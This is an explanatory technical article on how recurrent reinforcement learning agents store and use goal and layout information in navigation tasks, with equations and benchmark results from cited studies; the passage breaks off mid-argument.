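# Whether recurrent reinforcement learning agents remember goals and layouts within an episode

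## What memory means for a navigating agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In a navigation task, the environment is a maze or building, usually simulated, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal. Suppose the agent sees the goal at the end of a corridor, turns a corner to get around an obstacle, and now sees only a blank wall. A few steps later, it reaches the goal. It may have kept the goal's location in its recurrent state, a vector of numbers that some neural networks pass from one time step to the next. If the goal stood in the same place throughout training, the location may have been stored in the network's weights. The agent may also have inferred the location from its own position and heading, or it may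 not have stored the location at all and may just search well.

### Episodes, observations and beliefs

An episode is one run of a task from start to end. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and chooses an action $a_t$, such as a step forward or a turn. The state of the world, $s_t$, includes everything that affects what happens next, such as a goal hidden behind a wall. A task is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something the agent needs to act well.

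*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard example of a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot mapped its latest observation straight to an action, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. Some randomness in its choices helps, because the robot then sometimes picks the right action and is less likely to get stuck in a loop. To act really well, it has to use its earlier actions and observations.

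What it should extract from them is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states of the world given everything observed so far in the episode. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, the old belief $b$ gives way to

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ is the probability that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$ and $O$ the probability of the observation in $s'$. The sum shifts probability to wherever the action may have led. The factor in front then favours the places that fit what the agent now sees.

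Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, except that a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east, and does not see the goal. It now assigns probability 0.10 to cell 1 and 0.45 each to cells 2 and 4, since a start in cell 2 would probably have brought it to the goal. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736. Every observation so far has been the same, so this information comes entirely from the history. The agent needs it because the goal lies east of cell 2 but west of cell 4, and an agent that responds only to the current view cannot treat the two cells differently.

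Once an agent has the belief state, the rest of the history can't help it earn more reward. Computing the belief state exactly requires a model of the environment, and Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, note that this is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. A trained network can at best approximate the belief state, and may not need all of it. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue from control theory that a recurrent state need hold only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. If that carries over from their continuous control problems to mazes, an agent could remember which way to turn without having anything like a map.

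### Feedforward and recurrent policies

A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action. In a feedforward agent the probabilities depend on the current observation only:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

A recurrent agent first updates its recurrent state $h_t$ and then acts on that:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Designers normally reset $h$ at the start of each episode. Many also feed the previous action into $f$, as Lambrechts and colleagues do, which in principle lets the network track the agent's movements.

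Feedforward agents often receive a short, fixed-length stack of recent observations instead of a single one. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study using video-game-like tasks, distinguishes tasks in which the reward depends on a constant number of recent steps from tasks in which that number grows with the episode. A stack is enough for the first kind, such as a Breakout game with a disappearing ball, but not for the second, which includes the study's navigation game. In the corner example, a stack of four images would still contain the goal for three steps after it dropped out of view.

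Most of the recurrent agents in this literature use one of two network designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) or the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Simple recurrent networks have great difficulty in learning to connect events that lie far apart; Wierstra, Förster and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent policy gradients*, put the practical limit at about ten time steps. An LSTM adds memory cells that can hold a value for a long time, with learned gates that control what enters a cell, how much of it survives to the next step and how much of it affects the output. A GRU does something similar with fewer parts. With $\odot$ for multiplication element by element, its update is

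$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t,$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new state, computed from the observation and the old state. Where the gate $z_t$ is close to 0 the old number passes through almost unchanged, and where it is close to 1 the candidate replaces it.

Nothing in these equations obliges the network to keep the location of a goal. That has to come from training, and here the training is by policy gradient methods, which adjust the weights $\theta$ to make actions followed by higher return more likely (the return is the sum of later rewards, with distant ones usually counting for less). For a recurrent policy the basic estimate of the gradient is

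$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The average runs over a batch $B$ of recorded steps. The advantage, $A_t$, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy usually does from that point. A step along $g$ makes the action more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, which in turn depends on earlier states, the gradient also reaches the weights that encoded earlier observations in the state, though programmers often cut this chain after a limited number of steps (truncated backpropagation). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch for several updates and clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy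 far from the one that collected the data.

### Where the information can lie

The simplest place for an agent to find the goal's location is its current observation. If the goal is in view, or if the agent's input includes the goal's coordinates at every step, the agent doesn't need to remember where the goal is.

An agent's weights change over training, which may run to millions of steps, and then stay fixed, so they contain the same information in every episode. An agent that has trained for weeks in one building can have the floor plan in its weights, whether it is recurrent or feedforward. The weights cannot hold a fact specific to the current episode, such as which room contains the goal, but a recurrent agent can hold it in its recurrent state, which it fills afresh after each reset. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) similarly distinguishes memory of past observations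 in the same environment from skills that an agent reuses across tasks, and finds that many studies confuse the two.

People who build memory tasks can easily overlook that an agent can use its own body to store information. Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, point out that an agent can deal with ambiguous observations either by enriching its internal state or by moving so that its next observations are no longer ambiguous. An agent that sees a signal on the left and then stays close to the left wall has recorded the signal in its position. At the next junction, it can decide where to turn just by sensing that the left wall is near.

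Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, measured how well a simulated robot could navigate without internal memory. The robot drove down a corridor past two green markers, whose sides indicated which way to turn at each of two later junctions, giving four possible destinations. Simulated evolution, not a policy gradient method, set the controllers' weights. The best robot without internal memory reached the right destination in 71.7% of trials. It drifted to different parts of the corridor after different markers, and a separate network could predict its eventual destination with 84% accuracy from its position and heading 40 cm before the first junction.

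Two of the designs did have an internal state. In one, neurons retained some of their own past activity, and its best robot succeeded in 92.8% of trials. The other also had recurrent connections between those neurons and reached 96.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Carvalho and Nolfi then moved robots mid-run to positions that belonged to a different destination. The robot with no memory and the one without recurrent connections went to the destination that matched the new position in 98% of cases. The fully recurrent robot went back to its original destination in 60%. So the robot without recurrent connections relied on its position on the floor to preserve the information from the markers, even though it had the capacity for memory and its score would suggest it was remembering them.

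An agent's surroundings can also serve as memory, as a trail of breadcrumbs does. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without the shortest path visible on the ground. Agents with 16 weights per action that could see the path collected more reward than agents with 64 that could not. These were feedforward agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, so the path reduced the number of weights they needed, not the amount of recurrent state. Still, in any maze where an agent leaves or finds a visible mark, it may be relying on the mark instead of its own memory.

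### Decodable, used and needed

When researchers claim that an agent remembers something, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Information is decodable from an agent's recurrent state if a probe can predict it from that state. A probe is a separate model trained to predict a fact, such as the direction of the goal, from the recorded states of an agent with fixed weights. Information is used if changing it in the state changes the agent's actions. It is needed if no agent could do as well at the task without it.

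A probe can decode information from a network's memory that the agent doesn't use. For example, suppose a maze has a lamp at the entrance that is red in half the episodes and blue in the rest, and the goal's location doesn't depend on the colour. The network receives the colour at the first step, and training doesn't reward it for erasing that information, so a probe may well still decode the colour twenty steps later. Yet replacing the network's trace of red with its trace of blue wouldn't change the agent's route.

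Real networks can carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy was hardly any higher on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations, which is a reason to compare any probe result with what a probe can read from the inputs and from an untrained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, likewise classes probing as a way to read information out of a network, not as a way to find the variables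 that cause its behaviour.

To show that an agent uses the information in its state, one has to erase part of the state or overwrite it and watch what the agent does. Moving the robot along its corridor was a similar intervention, but on its position instead of its network. Better scores are weaker evidence of this. Wang and colleagues observe that a memory module also adds parameters and changes how training proceeds, so a recurrent agent may outscore a feedforward one for reasons unrelated to remembering.

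Need is a claim about every possible agent, and no experiment on a single agent can establish it. Sometimes a short argument about the task can. Take a T-maze in which a cue at the start, left or right with equal probability, indicates the correct turn at the far end, and let the agent move only forward until it gets there. At the junction it receives the same observation after either cue. A feedforward agent must then turn left with the same probability $p$ in both cases, and its chance of success is

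$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. The cue is needed, and only an internal state can supply it. Give the agent room to step sideways and the proof fails, because the observation at the junction may now depend on the cue. In the double T-maze, indeed, the fully recurrent robot used its internal record of the markers to recover after a displacement, but another robot did about as well without such a record. There the information was used and not needed.

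### Measuring navigation

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Studies set the criterion differently. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend that the agent must itself signal that it has finished, within a distance of twice its body width from the goal, so that blundering past the goal does not count. They also proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

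$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. Say the shortest path is 10 metres in each of four episodes. The agent reaches the goal after 10 metres in the first, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, and fails in the fourth. The success rate is 75%, but SPL is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4$, or about 0.44.

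SPL is still in general use, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes it as a key metric. It is useful for studying memory because an agent that has to search again for a goal it has already seen usually takes a longer path and scores lower. However, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL does not penalize turning on the spot, so an agent that stops at every junction to look around can score as well as one that remembers the junction. The paper also warns against comparing SPL between datasets with very different path lengths, since a small detour lowers the score far more on a short route than on a long one.

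### Which tasks test memory

Neither measure is evidence of memory unless the task requires memory. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal criterion based on the gap between an informative event and the decision that depends on it. If the event begins at step $t_e$ and lasts $\Delta t$ steps, and the decision comes at step $t_r$, the gap is $t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$. A cue visible only at step 0 that determines a turn at step 10 has a gap of 10. A task is memory-intensive if every such gap exceeds 1.

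A task can test memory for a goal only if the goal's location is not supplied at every step. In the common task that Anderson and colleagues call PointGoal, the agent receives the coordinates of its target. If it also receives its own position and heading throughout, it can work out the direction of the goal from the current input alone, though it may still need to remember the layout to find a way around the walls. The goal must also move between episodes, because otherwise training can encode its location in the agent's weights.

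To test layout memory, a task must keep the agent from seeing the whole layout at once and must change the layout between episodes. Anderson and colleagues found that published protocols ranged from testing agents in buildings they had never entered to testing them in the same environment where they had trained for days or weeks. They asked researchers to report the exact amount of prior exposure. In a familiar building, an agent may find a short path using only what training stored in its weights. Its weights can't hold the layout of an unfamiliar building, but it may still be guided by what is in view. Shchendrigin and colleagues remark that in DeepMind Lab and MiniWorld, two widely used sets of first-person 3D environments, agents often rely on perceptual shortcuts instead of long-term memory.

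## How training teaches a network to keep a cue

In the T-maze, where a cue at the start of a blank corridor indicates the correct turn at the end, a feedforward agent succeeds half the time. If a maze chains $n$ such junctions, each with its own independent cue, the chance of getting every turn right is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is 12.5% for three junctions, about 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. Chaining makes lucky guesses negligible, while the agent still has to hold only one bit at a time.

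*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic tests, includes a task that measures how many steps an agent can remember a single bit for. A recurrent agent did far better than two feedforward agents, which learned nothing at any length above 1. The two kinds of agent also used different training algorithms, but no algorithm could have taught the feedforward agents the task.

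### From the reward back to the cue

Consider a network with a single memory number $c$. The cue is $x = +1$ for left and $x = -1$ for right. At the first step the network stores $c_0 = wx$, where $w$ is a writing weight. Each step along the corridor multiplies the stored number by a retention factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so that $f^T w x$ remains after $T$ steps. At the junction the agent turns left with probability

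$$p = \sigma(u f^T w x),$$

where $u$ is a reading weight and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Let a correct turn earn 1 and a wrong turn 0. An agent that has learned nothing yet expects 0.5, so the advantage $A$ is $+0.5$ after a correct turn and $-0.5$ after a wrong one. After a left cue and a left turn, the policy gradient for the writing weight is

$$A\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w} = A\,(1-p)\,u f^T.$$

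This is positive if $u$ is positive, so the update raises $w$. A left cue followed by a wrong turn also raises $w$, because the advantage and the derivative both change sign. The same holds for both turns after a right cue. Every episode therefore changes $w$ in the same direction, and the traces of the two cues move apart until they produce different turns.

The gradient for $u$ is also proportional to $w$, so if both weights were exactly zero, neither would ever change. Networks start with small random weights, so the cue leaves a faint trace that learning amplifies. Once $u$ and $w$ have the same sign, the gradient for $f$ is positive, and the rewards that train the network to write and read the cue also train it to hold the cue for longer.

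The agent needs no model of the maze to learn this. Wierstra and colleagues derive the gradient for recurrent policies by writing the probability of an episode as a product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's own action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the action terms depend on the network's weights. The resulting gradient estimate is noisy because it credits every forward step in the corridor with the reward at the junction, although those steps had nothing to do with the choice of turn. Even if all episodes earned the same reward, the variance of the estimate would grow in proportion to their length. To reduce the noise, they subtracted a prediction of the return, which a second LSTM made from the history so far.

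### Gates and long corridors

The factor $f^T$ is the difficulty with long corridors. In an LSTM, the memory cells follow

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t,$$

where $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate for new content, $i_t$ the input gate and $f_t$ the forget gate. Despite its name, a forget gate near 1 preserves the old value. The network computes both gates afresh at each step. Along the direct path from the junction back to the cue, the gradient shrinks by the product of the forget gates:

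$$\left.\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_0}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t.$$

Over 50 steps, forget gates of 0.9 leave about 0.005 of the gradient, and gates of 0.99 leave about 0.6. The gradient also flows through indirect paths, because the old state affects the gates and the candidate. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber, 2023) gives the full factor for a simplified LSTM whose cells feed back only to themselves, which is the forget gate plus one term for each of these two effects.

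The same product determines how much of the cue remains in memory. A cell with forget gates of 0.9 has lost 99.5% of the cue by the junction. The correction that travels back to the cue is just as weak, so a network that forgets quickly is also slow to learn to keep the cue. It helps that the gates depend on the input, because training can bring the forget gate close to 1 in the blank corridor and close to 0 when a new cue appears. In a GRU, $1 - z_t$ acts as the forget gate.

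Bakker (2001) gave an early demonstration in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*. His agent moved through corridors of 5 to 70 steps, with ten training runs at each length. A run counted as a success if the agent turned correctly more than 80% of the time while still exploring. With only three memory cells, the LSTM succeeded in every run up to length 50 and in gradually fewer runs at longer lengths. A simple recurrent network without gates failed at much shorter lengths, as did a lookup table with one bit that the agent could switch on and off. Replacing the blank corridor observations with random numbers hardly affected either neural network.

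Bakker trained the network with Advantage learning, which estimates how good each action is and picks the best, so his result is not evidence about policy gradient methods. Wierstra and colleagues later trained an LSTM with a policy gradient on the same kind of maze and report better results than earlier methods. Bakker also noticed a difficulty that applies to both approaches. An untrained agent wanders, so the delay between seeing the cue and reaching the junction is at first much longer than the corridor requires, and it varies between episodes. The agent has to learn to walk to the junction before it can learn what the cue is for.

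### How simple the memory can be

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in sufficiently predictable worlds a linear memory is enough, meaning one that multiplies its old state by a matrix and adds a term for the new input. Their starting point is the belief update, which multiplies old probabilities by the likelihood of the new observation. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition. What stands in the way is the sum over possible previous states, but if each action takes every state to its own distinct successor, that sum has only one term. The log-belief then follows

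$$w_t = P(a_{t-1})\,w_{t-1} + \log O(o_t \mid \cdot),$$

where $P$ merely reorders the entries, and normalizing $\exp(w_t)$ gives the exact belief. The memory needs one number per state of the world. A step into a wall breaks the condition, since two cells then lead to the same one.

Their second result covers worlds in which transitions are deterministic except with a small probability of order $\varepsilon$. They construct a linear filter that multiplies its old state by $1-\delta$ at each step, much as a forget gate does. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the filter's long-run rate of misidentifying the true state falls in proportion to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, as fast as the best possible filter's. Zhao and colleagues list a T-maze among the benchmarks with such predictable transitions. But the version of the theorem for worlds that respond to actions also assumes that no two states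 produce the same observation probabilities. A T-maze with a blank corridor violates this assumption, because the corridor looks the same after either cue.

Both prove that a suitable memory exists, but training may still fail to find it. Zhao and colleagues trained PPO agents with different memories on a ring of 12 positions. A memory of 12 numbers is enough in theory, but a standard linear network trained from scratch needed 256 to match a trainable version of their filter. Even then, it scored lower than agents given the hand-built filter.

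### Remembering the cue and going to get it

An agent can also fail a memory task for reasons other than forgetting. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how far back an agent must remember from the credit assignment length, which is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more total reward than the alternatives.

The Passive T-Maze shows the cue at the starting position and penalizes every delay on the way to the junction. The agent must remember the cue for the whole episode, but its moves in the corridor have immediate consequences, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the Active T-Maze, the cue lies one step behind the agent, away from the junction. The agent has to step back to see it, and that first step is rewarded only at the end of the episode. By this analysis, Bakker's maze tests both memory and long-term credit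 assignment.

Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers, networks that look back over past observations instead of compressing them into a recurrent state. In the passive maze, Transformers succeeded at up to 1,500 steps. LSTMs faltered at 250, where they earned less than the best memoryless policy, even though the training sequences covered whole episodes. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The Transformers could remember for that long, so they had failed to learn that fetching the cue was worthwhile. Ni and colleagues trained these agents with double DQN, a value-based method, and the exact lengths may not carry over to policy gradients. But in any maze where the agent must first look for the goal, a low score may be poor evidence of how well the agent can remember.

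### When the gradient stops short of the cue

Programmers truncate backpropagation because the computer must store the network's intermediate values for every step the gradient covers. IMPALA, a widely used policy gradient system, trains on fixed-length segments of experience. Each segment starts with the recurrent state from the end of the previous one, but gradients don't flow back into the previous segment.

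Suppose segments last 20 steps, the network stores the cue at step 0, and the junction comes at step 30. The reward can then change how the network reads its state and how it keeps that state from step 20 onwards, but no gradient passes directly from the reward to step 0.

The network may still learn to use the cue, because an input can leave a usable trace without any training to store it. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, tested this in Transformer controllers of a simulated quadrotor. When they hid the quadrotor's velocity, the controller had to infer it from earlier observations. Tracking error then rose by 34% if they cut all gradients through the stored history but let the controller read it, and by 107% if they removed access to the history. With exact velocity readings, neither change mattered. They trained by differentiating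 through the simulator, which ordinary policy gradient methods don't do. A string of recent positions is also probably easier to recover from an untrained trace than a cue seen once.

A network can also retain a cue over longer gaps than the ones it learned from. Short corridors can teach it to store the cue and keep its forget gate high whenever the view is blank, and because the weights are the same at every step, this can also work in longer corridors. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves 82% of the cue after 20 steps and 37% after 100, but the agent needs only the cue's sign, which stays the same. Navigation agents without vision, trained on 256-step segments, use about 1,000 steps of history.

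Such an extension can fail because over a long episode the rest of the state may drift to values that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found evidence of this in language models. Models that always started from a zero state and trained on short texts often broke down on longer ones. Starting some training sequences from the final state of another sequence fixed this, and 500 extra training steps extended the usable length from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. Carrying the state, but not the gradient, from one chunk of a text to the next also worked, and IMPALA uses the same arrangement. However, the study mainly measured whether the models still predicted text well, which they can do without recalling anything from far back.

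Truncation may also make it harder for a network to learn which observations to ignore. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) reports that recurrent value estimators trained on truncated segments let old, uninformative observations influence their estimates.

In theory, truncation can be nearly harmless. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, prove that the error in a step's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with the step's distance from the edges of the window. Their proof assumes that the influence of one state on later states also fades exponentially. That influence fades very slowly in a cell that holds a cue, so the guarantee is weakest for tasks that need long memory.

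Two experiments compare truncated with untruncated gradients. Both use real-time recurrent learning, which keeps a running record of how each weight has affected the current state, so it doesn't need to store earlier steps. For an ordinary recurrent network with $N$ units, the computation per step grows as $N^4$, but it becomes manageable if each unit feeds back only to itself. Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, tested such a network in a value-based agent that learned from each step as it came. The task had a cue, a wait and a question. When the gradient reached back only one step, the return fell to near zero for waits longer than 16 steps. With the full gradient, the same network's return stayed near the maximum for waits of up to 48 steps.

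Irie and colleagues ran the comparison with a policy gradient agent built on IMPALA, in two first-person tasks from DeepMind Lab. In the first, the agent has to pick the object that differs from one it saw earlier, and episodes last about 100 steps. In the second, called watermaze, the agent has to find a hidden platform and then return to it, and episodes last about 1,000 steps. Each score is a mean over three training runs.

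| Segment length | Object task, truncated | Object task, full gradient | Watermaze, truncated | Watermaze, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 15.8 | 40.2 |
| 50 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| 100 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 54.8 |

Segment length also determines how often the weights change and how the agent estimates returns, so only comparisons within a row isolate the effect of truncating the gradient. In the object task, truncation stopped mattering once segments reached 50 steps. In watermaze, the full gradient helped at every length, but three runs are too few to estimate the gap precisely, given standard deviations of four to five points in the last row. Training truncated at 50 steps still achieved most of the score, even though episodes were twenty times as long. Irie and colleagues conclude that watermaze was their only task that needed untruncated gradients,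 since a long enough segment sufficed in the others, including a Procgen game. In these runs, they froze the vision network and trained only the recurrent layer and the layers after it.

### Stale states in PPO

PPO has a separate problem because it updates the weights several times on the same batch. The recurrent states recorded with that batch come from the old weights, so they are stale after the first update. If later updates still start from these states, the new policy can look more similar to the old one than it is, which weakens the clipping meant to prevent large changes. Recomputing the states every few updates addresses this. The developer kandouss tested this fix in *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM*, using two gridworlds with three runs each. It greatly improved the reward in a task of cycling between several goals, but made little difference in a cluttered room where an agent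 could simply head for a visible goal. A recurrent agent may therefore do badly at a memory task because of how its updates were programmed.

### Replacing an old cue

In the ordinary T-maze, a network could store the first cue it sees and then never change its state. Shchendrigin and colleagues prevent this with the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors in which each new cue replaces the last. The agent sees the cue for one step at the start of each corridor, and after that it sees only its position in the corridor. The researchers trained each agent ten times in each of 16 settings, which combined 1, 3, 5 or 10 corridors with a maximum length of 5 or 10 steps and with fixed or random lengths. The success rate is the share of 100 test episodes that the agent completed correctly. With fixed lengths, the success rates were as follows.

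| Corridors | Guessing | Feedforward, length 5 | Feedforward, length 10 | PPO-LSTM, length 5 | PPO-LSTM, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The feedforward agent stays close to the $(1/2)^n$ success rate expected from guessing, except with random lengths, where it did worse. It scored about 0.25 for a single corridor, so it must have had trouble with more than the missing cue. PPO-LSTM scored at least 0.98 in all eight settings with random lengths. It may have found these easier than the long fixed corridors because they include short gaps it could learn from, but the evidence for a difference comes from only two settings. The paper reports 0.69 ± 0.31 for one of them and describes 0.31 as a standard error over ten runs.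 Ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above 0.17, so either there were fewer runs or 0.31 is a different statistic.

Agents with other kinds of memory did worse than the LSTM. The best of them, Fast and Forgetful Memory, which lets old traces fade by a fixed scheme, was perfect in seven of the eight fixed settings but scored 0.03 or less with random lengths and five or more corridors. A Transformer agent rarely did better than guessing. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's better results to its trainable forget gate. However, they trained it with different software from Fast and Forgetful Memory, a higher initial learning rate and much smaller batches, and any of these could have contributed.

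Their comparison of PPO agents with an LSTM, a GRU and an ungated recurrent network is better evidence about gates. They trained these agents on fixed corridors and tested them on different numbers and lengths of corridors. The ungated network succeeded in only a few of the tests. The GRU handled new numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, new lengths. The LSTM handled new lengths best. In a separate test, LSTM agents trained on random lengths of up to 5 had partial success in corridors of 10, so they had learned to retain the cue for longer than the gaps in training. Training sequences were 128 steps long, far longer than any corridor, so results from the Endless T-Maze provide little evidence about cues that fall outside the span the gradient covers.

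The results were very different in the second task, Color-Cubes, where the agent has to remember locations. It moves on a grid and must go to a cube of a given colour. The agent sees the cubes' positions and colours only at the start of each search and whenever a cube jumps to a new cell, so it must rely on memory the rest of the time. On the easiest level there is one cube to find, and it does not move. PPO-LSTM succeeded in only 52% of episodes. The three agents with other kinds of memory succeeded in all of them and the feedforward agent in none, so the LSTM had trouble with a task that other networks with memory could learn.

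The two harder levels have three cubes on a 5-by-5 grid, three searches in a row and a 30% chance of a jump at each step. On the hardest level, the updates after a jump omit the colours, so the agent must work out which cube moved. All five agents scored zero on both levels. Shchendrigin and colleagues take this to mean that an agent needs more than the ability to forget old information when it must also keep several facts up to date. However, they don't report results for an agent that sees the whole grid at every step. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the agents failed to remember the cubes or failed to learn the task at all.

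## When recurrent agents beat feedforward agents, and when they do not

A score difference between a recurrent and a feedforward agent is as hard to interpret as the zeros in Color-Cubes, because the agents differ in more than memory. If they score alike, remembering may not have helped with the task, or the recurrent agent may not have learned to remember what would have helped.

In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents to move simulated bodies and hid either the positions or the velocities of the joints from some of them. In most of these tasks, recurrent agents with half of the input outscored feedforward agents with all of it. Memory can't explain this gap, because recovering the hidden half would only give the recurrent agents what the feedforward agents already received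 at every step.

Atari games may be a milder case, since researchers usually assume that the last four frames show everything an agent needs in most of them. Irie and colleagues gave four frames to both recurrent and feedforward agents. The recurrent agent, trained with truncated gradients, still scored higher in all five games of their main comparison, with 305 against 234 in Breakout and 12,401 against 4,640 in Seaquest. Outside that comparison, the feedforward agent scored higher in Skiing. In the five games, either four frames are not quite enough or recurrence helped in some other way, and the scores alone don't show which.

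General training settings also affect the results. In a small maze, Tao and colleagues compared training on 64 parallel copies of the environment with training on 256, keeping the total number of steps the same. The agents generally did better with 256 copies, which meant larger batches and fewer updates. Wider networks also raised the return in one of the walking tasks, though each increase in width helped less. Tuning such settings only for the recurrent agent can produce a gap that looks like a benefit of memory.

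### Mazes where recurrence added little

Procgen is a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, some of which have a "memory" mode that enlarges the world and limits the agent's view to the area around it. Irie and colleagues tried this mode in four games, including Maze, with 500 training levels. The LSTM agent did noticeably better than the feedforward agent only in Dodgeball, where it scored 12.7 against 10.1 on the training levels. It had no notable advantage in Maze, even though much of the maze was out of sight. These were preliminary runs, and the paper gives no scores for Maze.

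A feedforward agent may tie with an LSTM agent in a maze like this because it searches well enough without remembering anything, and its weights may hold parts of the 500 levels. Or memory might have helped if the LSTM had learned to use it. The tie therefore shows only that this training didn't produce a useful memory, not that the task has no use for one.

The ordinary Maze is easier to explain, because the agent sees a picture of the whole maze at every step. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a feedforward network that another group had trained with PPO to find a piece of cheese in such mazes. About halfway through its 15 convolutional layers, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, whose positions roughly correspond to positions in the picture. In 11 of these channels, high values mark the position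 of the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values computed from a different maze. They measured the effect at squares where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. The swap changed the network's preferred action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single value in one channel to a high number often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

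This network represents the goal's location and acts on it, but it has no memory. It computes the channels afresh from each picture, so if someone erased the cheese, the next set of channels would contain no information about where it had been. A recurrent agent that sees its goal could also compute the location from the current observation. Finding the goal's location inside a network is therefore evidence of memory only when the current observation doesn't show where the goal is.

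The network's weights also hold information about the goal. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. When Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. An observer who saw only the training mazes could mistake this habit for knowledge of where the cheese is in the current episode.

### The hidden maze

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) hid a maze's walls and goal from the agent, which saw only a green spot at its own location. The agent had to find the walls by trying to move and seeing whether the spot moved. They trained a recurrent PPO agent on 128 of these mazes, with ten training runs. It reached the goal in 85% of episodes on the training mazes, but did no better than a random policy on new ones.

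The training score required some memory. The picture for a given cell is the same in every maze, so a feedforward agent would have to use the same action probabilities there in all 128, even where the correct turns differ. A recurrent agent can instead use its history to work out which maze it is in. Each attempted move has two possible outcomes, and at best an outcome rules out half of the remaining mazes. Since

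$$\log_2 128 = 7,$$

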